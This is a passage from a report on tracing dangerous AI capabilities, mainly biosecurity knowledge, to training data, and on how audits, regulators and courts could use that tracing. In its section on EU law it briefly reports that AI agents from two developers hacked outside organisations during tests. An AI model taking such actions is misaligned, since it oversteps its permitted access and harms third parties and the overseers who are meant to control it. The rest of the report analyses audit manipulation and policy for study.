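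One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing a thing and can't easily get from text. But the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the trial and attributed more of the result to the models. Their report, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), draws on the participants' conversations and finds that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. An earlier SecureBio article, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and argues that biosecurity experts rely too much on would-be attackers' inexperience to stop them from succeeding.

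This disagreement matters for attribution. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, a model with better knowledge would give users more real help, and the data behind that knowledge would be worth tracing. If the main obstacle was manual skill, training on a collection of protocols could raise a model's score a lot without much changing what its users can do.

On computer-based tasks, models already help beginners much more. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds for longer ones. Chan and colleagues report that participants who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. However, several of the tasks came from benchmarks that developers use to test models, and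 a model that does well on a benchmark can be expected to help a person do well on it too.

Newer benchmarks may come closer to real work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. It argues that benchmarks that use images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. A regulator could use the grades on such tasks as the query for an audit, and would probably get a different list of influential documents than with WMDP. The new list might include more text that explains why experiments go wrong and less text full of facts about viruses.

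To trace the assistance itself to the protocols, someone would have to train two models, one with the protocols and one without, and give each to a different group of beginners. None of these trials did that. If 6.6 percent of people finished with the full model and half of those successes depended on the protocols, a trial would need about 670 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Counting intermediate steps would reduce that number, but the trial would still be much larger than any that researchers have tried, and training the second model would add to the cost.

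### When the model can look things up

Most of the experiments described so far tested what a model could do from memory. A model with a search tool can also use facts it doesn't remember. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave their own models each question along with the abstract it came from. The filtered models did well because they could use the facts in the abstracts without having learned them in training.

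An abstract supplied in this way affected the answer but not the model's parameters, so training data attribution can't detect it. Such contributions are easier to investigate than those from training data. If the developer logs what the model retrieved, an investigator can delete one document from the search results, run the same request again and see what changes. This removal test takes only as much compute as generating an answer. As in other removal tests, redundancy can hide a document's contribution, since the model may find the same information on the next page of results.

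In the trial on computer-based tasks, the comparison group could search the whole internet and still did far worse than people with a language model. This is evidence against O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that a model adds little when the information is easy to find, because a person could do the search without it. Part of what the model adds must be the ability to find the right document, understand it and apply it to the problem. Chan and colleagues make the related point that software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on their results can make a system much more capable than the model alone.

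The model's facts may come from a search, and its skill in using them probably comes from millions of documents on all kinds of subjects, which no regulator could sensibly remove. A training-data audit can still usefully trace knowledge that the model couldn't have looked up. If the licensed protocols are available only to the publisher's customers, leaving them out of training would keep them from most users. Leaving out the open-access journals would accomplish much less, because a model with a search tool could still read them.

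## Who could distort the result, and what records would expose it

An audit may determine who gets paid, fined or sued, and some of the people with a stake in the result also supply the evidence. Most research on attribution nevertheless assumes that everyone involved wants the right answer.

### Suppliers who want more credit or less blame

The publisher of the laboratory protocols would want a high attribution score if the developer paid royalties by contribution, and a low one if a regulator were looking for the source of a dangerous capability. The publisher controls only its own documents, but in some experiments that much control was enough to change the score.

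*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who updates a model regularly and pays for data by influence score. For each test item, the owners of the 100 highest-scoring training items receive a fixed amount. The attacker is a supplier who can't see the other suppliers' data, the model's parameters or the scores, and who makes only small changes to its own items. In one attack, the supplier knows roughly what data the developer uses and trains imitation models to learn which changes would raise its payment. In the other, the supplier only needs to query the developer's previous model. This second attack works because many attribution methods give unusual items high scores.

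Some of this extra credit may have been deserved, because an unusual item can affect a model more than an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues measured payments but did not test whether the altered items also contributed more.

*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) attacks a different measure, the memorization score, which compares how often a classifier labels an item correctly when it has trained on that item and when it hasn't. The attackers are sellers who act alone and don't know the exact scoring formula. Some experiments estimated the score by training 100 models, and distorted images still scored much higher than ordinary ones. The classifiers had really memorized the distorted images, but the score rewards memorization whether or not it makes the model better at anything else. A capability audit avoids this problem if its query is the model's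 error on separate test questions.

In distributed training, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server combines their model updates and estimates how much each participant contributed. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), Gao, Hui and colleagues let the lowest-ranked of ten participants add artificial examples of the kinds its own data lacked. Its rank rose sharply, and the estimated contributions of most honest participants fell. A common filter for suspicious updates caught the attacker in at most 2 percent of rounds, whereas picking a participant at random would have caught it in 10 percent.

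Gao and colleagues describe the shared model's accuracy as stable, but it fell by as much as 4 points in some cases and rose by as much as 7 in others. Where accuracy rose, the attacker may have made a real contribution, though with data it had generated rather than collected. The attack also did little for participants who already ranked near the top. The attack matters less for most language models, because one company usually holds all the pretraining data.

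A publisher that wanted a low score for its licensed protocols could post them on the open web before the developer's crawl. It could then truthfully say that removing the licensed copies would barely change the model, because the crawled copies would remain.

### Developers who control the training run

A developer can affect the result without changing the data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes an attack by whoever trains the model. The data is fixed and the scores are calculated honestly, but the attacker chooses parameters that push a particular training item to the top of the ranking while keeping the model about as accurate. This works because many sets of parameters fit the data almost equally well but give different influence scores. Even multiplying all the parameters of a simple classifier by the same positive number changes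 the scores, although the classifier assigns the same labels as before.

Yadav and colleagues proved that the attack sometimes can't work, because no choice of parameters can bring an item to the top. It also worked less well for the very highest ranks when the scores were recalculated with test items the attacker hadn't seen. The researchers suggest checking whether the model's loss is at a minimum, but a large language model would normally fail that check even if its developer were honest.

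| Study | Attacker | Models tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A supplier who alters its own data | Small image classifiers and one small text model | The attacker's share of payments rose to 1.9–6.4 times the honest level (2.6 times for text) |
| Do and colleagues | A seller who alters its own data | Mainly small image classifiers, with a few tests on larger ones and on text | With ten altered images, scores rose by 0.43–0.62 in one type of classifier; the maximum score is 1 |
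| Gao and colleagues | One of ten participants in distributed training | Image classifiers | The attacker rose from last place to between second and seventh |
| Yadav and colleagues | Whoever trains the model | Simple classifiers of images, with up to about 206,000 parameters | A chosen item reached first place in 64–88% of attempts, with accuracy at most 3 points lower |

None of these attacks involved a large language model, and all were mainly attempts to raise a score. Raising one item's rank pushes others down, so a developer might try to protect one supplier by promoting another. But none of the four papers tests whether this could hide the contribution of a whole collection, so the regulator has little evidence either way about the kind of cheating that matters most in a capability audit.

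Researchers have done more work on how a developer could hide its use of a dataset. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, fine-tuned a model on real conversations between patients and doctors while pretending to have used only artificial ones. When they disguised the real data, for instance by rewording it, a standard membership test identified the artificial conversations as the source. Their own test, which checks the model's answers for a dataset's characteristic combination of wording and meaning, still found the real source. It works because a developer who removed every trace of the data would also lose what made it useful. However, the test can show only that a developer used the data, not that the data contributed to a capability.

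A developer may not need a sophisticated attack to distort the result. In the arithmetic experiments, rankings of individual blocks of text changed almost completely with the random seed, so a developer could train several similar models and release the one with the most convenient ranking. It could also delete the checkpoints or give the auditor an incomplete list of the training data.

### Picking the method that gives the wanted answer

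An auditor or a litigant can distort the result without altering the data or the model. Different kinds of attribution methods mostly disagree, so someone who tries enough of them may find one that supports their case. Suppose each of 12 methods has a 5 percent chance of wrongly identifying the protocols as a major source. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Related methods make similar errors, which would lower that figure.

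Choices within each method raise the figure further. Schoenegger and Roth point out that gradient methods can rank documents by the size of their effect or by how much they helped, and the two rankings can have different documents at the top. The query could be the letter of the correct answer or its full text. The choice of groups can matter even more. If two archives held the same papers, one side could report that removing one archive changed nothing, the other could report that removing both sharply lowered the score, and both calculations would be correct.

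The usual remedy is to choose the method, the query and the threshold for a positive result before anyone sees the scores. For attribution, the plan should also specify the groups of documents, what will replace any removed data, and how many models the auditor will retrain. The parties could deposit the plan with a court or a regulator. They could still run other analyses, but everyone would know which ones they had added after seeing the results.

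A developer who knew the test questions in advance could train the model with them in mind. The finding by Yadav and colleagues about unseen test items is a reason to keep the questions sealed until the developer has handed over the finished model. A party could also try many methods on an open model trained on similar data, then propose the one that favors it most. It would help if both sides had to agree on the method, or if the regulator chose it. Removal tests leave less room for this because they measure the effect directly, but the parties could still argue about which groups of data to remove and what to replace them with.

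### Records of what the model trained on

No method can make up for missing data. Suppose the developer secretly trained on a second collection of protocols, copied without permission. Attribution methods rank only the documents they are given, so the licensed protocols might rank highest because the closer match was left out, and their publisher would get the blame. A removal test could instead make the licensed collection look unimportant, because the secret protocols would keep the model's score up after the licensed ones were removed.

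The regulator's strongest check is to train a new model on the declared data alone. If the new model scored lower on virology than the released model by more than chance could explain, something would be missing from the developer's account. The regulator would need the full training recipe and the money for another training run. The regulator would also miss an omission if a model could learn the same things from the declared data as from the secret data.

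The simplest record is a complete manifest that lists every source, its version, the training stage that used it and how many times it was used. A manifest takes little effort if the developer writes it as the work proceeds. But without other evidence, readers have to trust the developer, and even an honest developer can make mistakes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites an investigation of widely used datasets that found ambiguous or missing information about their licenses and sources.

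A cryptographic commitment makes a manifest hard to change later. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which produces a short string that would be different if a single character of the file changed. This takes very little computing compared with training. The developer then publishes the strings or deposits them with the regulator. They reveal practically nothing about the content, but the regulator can later use them to check that the developer has handed over the same files. However, the developer could commit to one set of files and train on another, or leave a file out of the manifest.

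*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to close that gap, called proof of training data, in which the developer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of parameters. The developer commits to the random seed in advance, which would make it harder to try many seeds and keep the most convenient run. The verifier can also test checkpoints, because a model predicts text unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a checkpoint shows no such effect for text that the developer claims to have just used, the developer's account is probably false. The paper's procedures caught all the attacks known from earlier research on a related kind of proof.

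*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a more direct check. The developer supplies a series of checkpoints and identifies the data used between them, and the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next to see whether the results match. Repeating all of it would mean training the model again, so a verifier would normally choose a sample. Suppose the checkpoints divide the run into 100 segments and the verifier repeats 10, chosen at random. The verifier has about a 90 percent chance of catching undeclared data if the developer used it in 20 segments, but a 10 percent chance if the developer used it in only one.

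One segment of training could hold all the data that matters. A hundredth of Olmo 3's pretraining is about 59 billion tokens, while the biosecurity case study that ranked individual tokens used only 130 million. The developer could also train on private data first and present the result as an untrained starting model, so the verifier has to check the starting point too. Developers may be reluctant to hand over checkpoints for commercial reasons.

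*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the procedure of Choi and colleagues doesn't work when the developer can't know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning. It also lists proving that a model did *not* train on something as a problem for future research. *Training Witnesses* (2026) partly addresses this problem. During training, the developer adds entries to a cryptographic record and can't rewrite earlier ones without leaving evidence. A verifier with access to the model and all the training data can use the record to check whether the developer used a given item. The protection is narrower if the verifier has only the finished model. Even a valid proof that the developer didn't use one exact text wouldn't rule out training on a reworded copy.

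Many developers won't show their training data to outsiders, but with zero-knowledge proofs they may not have to. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer cryptographically commits to the data and the model's parameters, then proves that training on that data produced those parameters. Auditors can later request the results of calculations on the committed material. In principle, these could include influence scores, which a regulator could use to trace a dangerous capability without reading the dangerous documents.

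The survey describes proofs of training as early prototypes, and Huang and colleagues say the proofs require a prohibitive amount of computation. A valid proof would expose a developer who had trained on undeclared data during the part of the run it covers, but it could not show where the declared data came from. If the developer had copied the secret protocols into a file labeled "web pages" and declared that file, the proof would still be valid.

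### Following a document through the pipeline

A developer may clean a document, split it and pack it together with others before training on it. This processing usually removes the link to the document's author. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents software that preserves the link by recording which source each line of training data came from and who wrote that source. The software can extend this record to the tokens the model receives. It needs sources that already track their authors, such as Wikipedia, because it doesn't identify authors itself.

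Xue tested the software on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with about 483,000 contributors. It slowed data processing by 1 to 4 percent in one common framework and by 2 to 19 percent in another, where the slowdown reached 41 percent on Linux source code. The benefit was largest when a contributor had worked on few records. One person had worked on 99 of 10,000 records, so a developer who had to discard the whole dataset for lack of such a system would delete 101 times as much as necessary.

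This kind of record would make a removal test much more precise for the regulator, because it would identify every piece of the protocols in the final data. But a developer can't reconstruct it for an existing dataset, and it omits any document the developer never registered. The records are also ordinary files under the developer's control, so an outsider would need a commitment made when they were created to be sure that nobody had edited them since.

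Knowing which records came from an author also doesn't show what the model learned from them. Xue fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers based on the Wikipedia pages, then tried to make it forget particular contributors. After the more effective of two unlearning methods, the model could still reconstruct 50 to 88 percent of the answers linked to those contributors when given part of the text. The unlearning may have been too weak, or the model may have learned the same facts from other people's contributions.

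### Models designed to reveal their sources

A developer could also train a model to label its answers with their sources. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset a label and taught two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right label to an answer whenever the prompt contained a special marker. On new questions related to five datasets, including WMDP, the models gave the right label about 96 percent of the time. They often did so even when the answer was a single letter, which gives a text search almost nothing to match.

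However, a separate model with only a billion parameters, trained to identify the dataset from the text, was correct about 98 percent of the time. So a method can score high on this test without detecting what caused the answer. The five datasets were also very different, ranging from medical advice to facts about invented authors. Journals and laboratory protocols that cover the same virology would be much harder to tell apart, and if both contributed to an answer, a label wouldn't show how the model that gave the answer would have performed without one of them.

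The method requires the developer's cooperation throughout training, because the model trains on each example both with and without the label. It can't be added to a finished model. A dataset that the developer didn't declare would have no label, so the model might attribute its influence to whichever declared dataset looked most similar. Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false labels.

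Separable modules come closer to measuring contribution. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI presented FlexOlmo, a design in which data owners train separate parts of a language model on their own data and can later withdraw them. If one module had been trained on the protocols alone, the regulator could switch it off and repeat the virology test within hours to see how much the finished system depends on that module.

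With the protocol module switched off, the model could still differ from one trained without the protocols, because its other parts might have developed differently. The shared part of the model may also have learned the same facts from the journals or the web. Someone could hide an undeclared collection in the shared part's training data, and switching off the protocol module wouldn't remove what the model learned from it. The developer also has to choose this design before training, and it may reduce the model's performance.

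### What an auditor can do with less access

Outside auditors often can't see a commercial model's parameters, and some can't even send it questions. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies whether auditors could use a proxy model instead. The auditor trains the proxy on the same data, calculates influence scores on it and applies them to the real model. Zhang and colleagues tested the scores by retraining the real model on 50 random subsets of the data.

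The proxy worked nearly as well as the real model if the two had a similar architecture, or basic network design. When the real model was GPT-2, its own scores had an LDS of 0.17, compared with 0.16 for a proxy two-thirds its size and 0.10 for one with 3 percent as many parameters. On images, architecture mattered more than size. Of two proxies with about 11 million parameters each, the one built like the real model had an LDS of 0.28 and the other had 0.10. Training a proxy to imitate the real model's answers made little difference, so an auditor who can only send the model questions may gain little from its answers.

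These results give an audit limited support because, even with full access, the scores for GPT-2 were only weakly related to the results of retraining. Scores from a copy of GPT-2 that had never trained on the data in question were slightly better (0.18) than those from the fine-tuned model (0.16). That helps an auditor with little computing power, but it also suggests that the scores mostly reflect which texts are generally useful for the test, rather than what one particular model learned from them. A small proxy might also lack the dangerous ability.

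All of these experiments assumed that the auditor had the complete training data. The public summaries that some disclosure laws require would not be enough to train a faithful proxy. An outsider who had only the protocols could still estimate how useful they would be to a similar model. That estimate might persuade a regulator to demand the developer's records, but it couldn't show whether the developer had used the protocols or left something else off its list.

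## What regulators, developers and investigators could use attribution for

How accurate an attribution estimate has to be depends on how it will be used. If a developer uses a ranking to choose a hundred documents for an expert to read, a mistake wastes some of the expert's time, whereas a regulator who uses the same ranking to fine a publisher could punish an innocent company by mistake.

### Which evidence each use needs

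In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues separate five questions about training data and set out what evidence bears on each.

| Row | Question | Relevant evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which data contributed? | Influence scores for a stated query and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
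| 2 | What might explain the contribution? | The documents' content, wording and structure, and a comparison of rival explanations | Whether the model really depended on the pattern that a reader noticed |
| 3 | Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions checked against evidence that played no part in forming them | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
| 4 | Does a change to the data help? | A comparison that isolates the change and also measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, or the change would work elsewhere |
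| 5 | How does the data shape the model's internal workings? | A separately tested account linking data, internal signals and behavior | Which data to choose next |

The rows don't form a sequence. A developer can show that removing some text works (row 4) without knowing how the model used that text (row 5). Matlin and colleagues had developers in mind, but a regulator can read row 4 as the question of whether removing the data would remove the ability.

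The next table orders five possible uses by how strong a claim about contribution each needs, starting with the one that needs none.

| Use | Rows needed | Cheaper check to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a developer excluded hazardous data | None | The developer's records, or a search for planted strings |
| Choosing what to filter from the next model | 1 to find candidates, 4 before relying on the filter | A keyword list or a classifier |
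| Investigating an incident | 1 and 2 for leads, 4 for a finding about the cause | A log of what the model looked up |
| Deciding which datasets deserve access controls | 4, repeated on several models | Expert judgment about the type of data |
| Assigning responsibility | 4, for one supplier's data and one model | Contracts and purchase records |

Influence scores can't confirm or refute a developer's statement that it excluded hazardous data, because that statement is about which documents were in the training set. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes a simpler check. Whoever writes a hazardous document would plant a random string in it, called a canary, and register the string with a regulator. Developers would have to search their training data for registered strings and discard any document that contained one. This takes far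 less computing than calculating influence scores, but it misses any document without a string. A capability test gives a rough second check. If a developer says it removed the virology data and the model still answers 80 percent of virology questions correctly, the regulator has reason to ask for the records.

Choosing what to filter is probably the best current use of attribution, because the developer can test the choice before relying on it. Influence scores suggest candidate documents, and reading the top ones (row 2) may suggest a rule that a program can apply to unscored text. The developer can then train two small models, one with the text the rule selects and one without it. If the scores were wrong, the test should show little benefit from filtering, and the developer will have lost only the time and compute spent on the experiment.

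Incident investigators have less room for error. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous laboratory advice that its developer thought it had filtered out of the training data. A ranking might give the investigators a useful lead, such as a mislabeled file. To report that the file caused the advice, they would need to repeat at least part of the training without it. They may not need to do this if they only want to prevent another incident, since the developer can remove the file from the next model's data either way.

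Justifying access controls requires a more general claim, because they affect every model that might be trained on the data, and a removal test on one model doesn't establish such a claim. The claim also depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as whether the ability is dangerous and whether the same data is already public. Holding a supplier responsible requires a narrower claim about that supplier and one model, but the supplier has much more to lose from an error.

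### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The developer has to name large public datasets, describe what it scraped from the web, and list the top tenth of internet domains by the amount of content taken from them, though small companies can list fewer. If the developer trained on text from another model that is on the EU market, it has to name that model, so someone auditing a distilled model would at least know which model it was distilled from.

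The summary leaves out most of what a capability audit would need. Developers don't have to list individual works or say how much of the training data came from each source. They report the total amount of text only as one of three very broad ranges.

For the regulator with three corpora, the summary would probably identify the main sources of the web crawl and perhaps the open-access journals, but it could contain almost nothing about the laboratory protocols. The European Commission asks for only limited information about licensed data because the rights holders already know what they licensed. That is reasonable if the purpose is to help authors enforce their copyright, but an outsider would learn least about the collection that the regulator suspects.

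In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries and found only five as of January 12, 2026, none from a major developer. The duty to publish had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

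A regulator could learn more from the technical documentation that the Act requires most developers to keep for the Commission's AI Office, which includes where the training data came from and how the developer filtered it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, even if the company has only refused a request for information. The Commission could therefore demand records about all three corpora. But the Act doesn't expressly let it order a second training run, which a full removal test would require.

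The Commission's first requests under these powers went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organizations during tests. The EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The issues Virkkunen named concern how the companies control their models, and an investigation could settle them without tracing any ability to its training data.

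California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether the developer bought or licensed any of them. This summary could reveal more about the protocols than the EU's does. SB 53, California's frontier-model law, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The developer must include a short, plain description of the incident but doesn't have to identify which data might have contributed to it.

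Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to estimate how much any data contributed to an ability. California's AB 2013 does require the developer to describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, but a sentence saying that laboratory protocols help the model answer scientific questions would probably be enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for a root-cause analysis after a serious incident, including the factors that contributed to the model's output. A developer could use attribution for that analysis, but the code doesn't require it.

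Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an organization that works on large-scale risks from AI, predicted in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) that governments would avoid such requirements. They expected regulators to see attribution as a niche research tool, developers to fight to keep their data secret, and the US government not to force disclosures that could help Chinese competitors. They thought it more plausible that a government would let approved auditors run attribution queries inside a company. An auditor could then look for the sources of a worrying answer without reading the whole dataset.

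### Proposals for biology data

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. For models trained mainly on genetic sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). The lower threshold depended only on the type of data, so nobody had to show what that data contributed to a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

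Kolt and colleagues propose a broader scheme in which developers would tell the government how they collected, curated and filtered the data for current and planned training runs. They would share evidence of dangerous capabilities more widely, including with independent experts and other developers in the scheme. Only the government would receive both kinds of information, so it would be in the best position to notice that a new ability had appeared after a change in the data. That would give investigators a lead, but it would be weak evidence that the data change contributed to the ability, because developers usually change many things between models.

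Hausenloy and colleagues propose requiring the largest developers to disclose the datasets themselves to an auditor. Companies that sell data would have to do the same, check who their customers are and report requests for certain datasets. In the running example, the publisher might have to report the sale of its protocols before anyone had trained on them. Sales reports would miss data that a developer generates with its own models. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that some abilities may not clearly trace back to particular training examples, which limits what an auditor could conclude even from a complete list.

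Bloomfield and colleagues would act earlier still, by restricting some pathogen data before it reaches developers. They sort it into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model might learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with a log of use |
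| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread and evade detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans more transmissible or harmful | Approval for each use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The operators would also stop researchers from removing the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data. An independent board of experts would turn the levels into precise rules for both privately funded and government-funded scientists.

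The proposal covers only new data, so it would not affect protocols and journal articles already published. It also assumes that measurements of what a virus does, which the higher levels restrict, are especially important for dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues, who make this assumption, point out that some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If that approach works broadly, restricting the measurements would achieve less, and the levels would need revision.

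Removal tests can check this assumption. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without viral data, and those models already provide evidence for row 4. If tests on other models also showed that a single viral family can account for most of the loss, the board could restrict a few kinds of data and leave the rest at a lower level.

### Whether attribution would reduce the risk

Experts disagree about how much any of this would improve safety. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped draw up a list of AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They suggest that tracing risky capabilities to particular training examples could help developers build safer datasets, though they say the methods need to become more efficient. They cite two works for this. In one of them, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues chose what to filter with a list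 of terms and a classifier rather than attribution. Their experiment is good evidence that removing the right data works, but it doesn't show that anyone needs attribution to find that data.

The Convergence Analysis researchers, working in June 2024, were more doubtful. Even assuming that attribution became accurate and affordable for large models, they expected its effects on society to bring only marginal benefits, and they didn't consider it critical for reducing any specific source of large-scale risk. They also saw a clear drawback, since developers could use the same methods to choose better data and build more capable models sooner. But they expected that attribution might substantially help researchers align models with human intentions, so they left open whether it would do more good than harm overall.

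Their doubts seem stronger for weapons knowledge than for bad tendencies. A developer who wants to remove knowledge about viruses can start by searching for text about viruses. It is much less obvious that wrong answers to school mathematics problems could make a model behave badly in general, and attribution did help find such examples. Still, a text's subject isn't always a reliable guide even for weapons knowledge, as Chen and colleagues found when a more accurate classifier made their filter less effective.

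Matlin and colleagues favor using attribution to choose pretraining data. They describe an experiment, which they haven't run, and say their position would fail if attribution didn't win. One team would use attribution on a first set of documents, about 10 billion tokens, to discover a property that makes text useful, then turn that property into a simple rule for selecting text from a separate set of about 20 billion tokens. A rival team would select text from the second set with a classifier, or according to how well an existing model predicts each document. Both teams would have the same total computing power, including whatever the first team used to discover its rule.

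Attribution is hard to justify when compared with other methods on the same budget. With the budget for scoring a whole pretraining corpus, a developer could instead filter the corpus with a classifier, train a second model on the rest, and measure the difference directly. Attribution is more likely to be worthwhile when the developer scores only a sample, or when a broad category contains both text that helps and text that hurts.

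For some decisions, the source of an ability doesn't matter. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. If the model gives a novice real help with a weapon, the developer has to deal with that wherever the knowledge came from. Attribution becomes relevant once someone proposes to change the training data or hold a supplier to account, so it would be sensible to fund testing of the model first.

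### The dangers of a map of sources

Tracing a dangerous capability to its training data could also help people who want that capability. Matlin and colleagues warn that the results could be used to poison a model's training data or to concentrate a harmful skill. For example, someone could fine-tune an openly available model on the documents ranked as contributing most to the capability. If the ranking were good, they might need much less text than if they gathered everything on the subject.

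The more useful such a map is, the more dangerous it is to publish. If it lists the same documents as a keyword search, it gives an attacker little help and doesn't help a developer design a better filter. If it finds important text that a search would miss, it helps both.

For attribution involving weapons knowledge, a regulator could use a trusted research environment of the kind that Bloomfield and colleagues describe. The regulator could send in its benchmark questions and receive one total for each of the three corpora, without learning which documents scored highest. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* suggests that companies could protect private or copyrighted text by revealing only the title or website of an influential source. That would be less suitable for weapons knowledge, because a list of titles would be the most sensitive part of the result.

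Attribution could also lead governments to restrict too much. Researchers have found that computer code and technical documentation contribute to many abilities, so a rule against sharing whatever contributes to a dangerous one would cover a lot of harmless material. Even a fairly accurate method would flag many datasets by mistake if few of them mattered. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 scientific datasets make a real difference to a dangerous ability. A method that catches 80 of them and flags 2 percent of the others would wrongly flag about 2,000 datasets, which is about 96 percent of all the datasets it flagged.

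Bloomfield and colleagues want to limit how much data restrictions hinder science. They would guarantee researchers a deadline for decisions, pointing to committees at the US National Institutes of Health that can take months to decide who may use human genetic data. They would also let researchers appeal to a neutral body, and would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. They want rules so clear that similar datasets always get the same treatment. Influence scores for individual documents would have trouble meeting that standard, because in the arithmetic experiments the rankings changed almost completely with the random seed. A scientist whose data became restricted because of such a score could reasonably appeal by arguing that another training run might have ranked the data too low to restrict.

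## What a court would require of the evidence

A scientist's appeal against a data restriction, or a victim's claim against a developer, could end up in court. The judge would first decide whether to admit the attribution evidence. The side relying on it would then have to satisfy the legal test of causation, to the standard of proof for that kind of case. A judge might admit a good influence score that is still not enough to prove causation.

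### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. In the summary by the law firm BLB&G (2026), an expert may give an opinion if three things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialized knowledge will help the court understand the evidence or decide the facts.
- The testimony has enough facts or data behind it and comes from reliable methods.
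- The expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

Rulemakers wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule in 2023. Before then, many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee. A judge who isn't persuaded that an attribution method is reliable should therefore exclude it, even if a jury might recognize its flaws.

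In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court explained how to judge reliability. It suggested five factors: testing, peer review, error rate, standards and general acceptance. No single factor is decisive, and judges can consider others.

Attribution does fairly well on testing, because a removal test can prove an influence score wrong. But a judge would want to know whether anyone had tested the method on a model like the one in the case. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had developed cancer after massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude their opinions, because the gap between the data and the conclusion was too great.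 An expert who had tested a method only on GPT-2 and then applied it to a model thousands of times larger would face the same objection. The other side could cite the protein models, because leaving out viral data made a clear difference only in the larger ones.

Peer review is less of an obstacle. Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions won an award at a leading machine learning conference, and other researchers have since published many criticisms of such methods. Such criticism is a normal part of peer review, but the opposing lawyer could quote it. Peer review of the method also doesn't show that the particular calculation in the case, with its own choice of query, checkpoints and damping, is sound.

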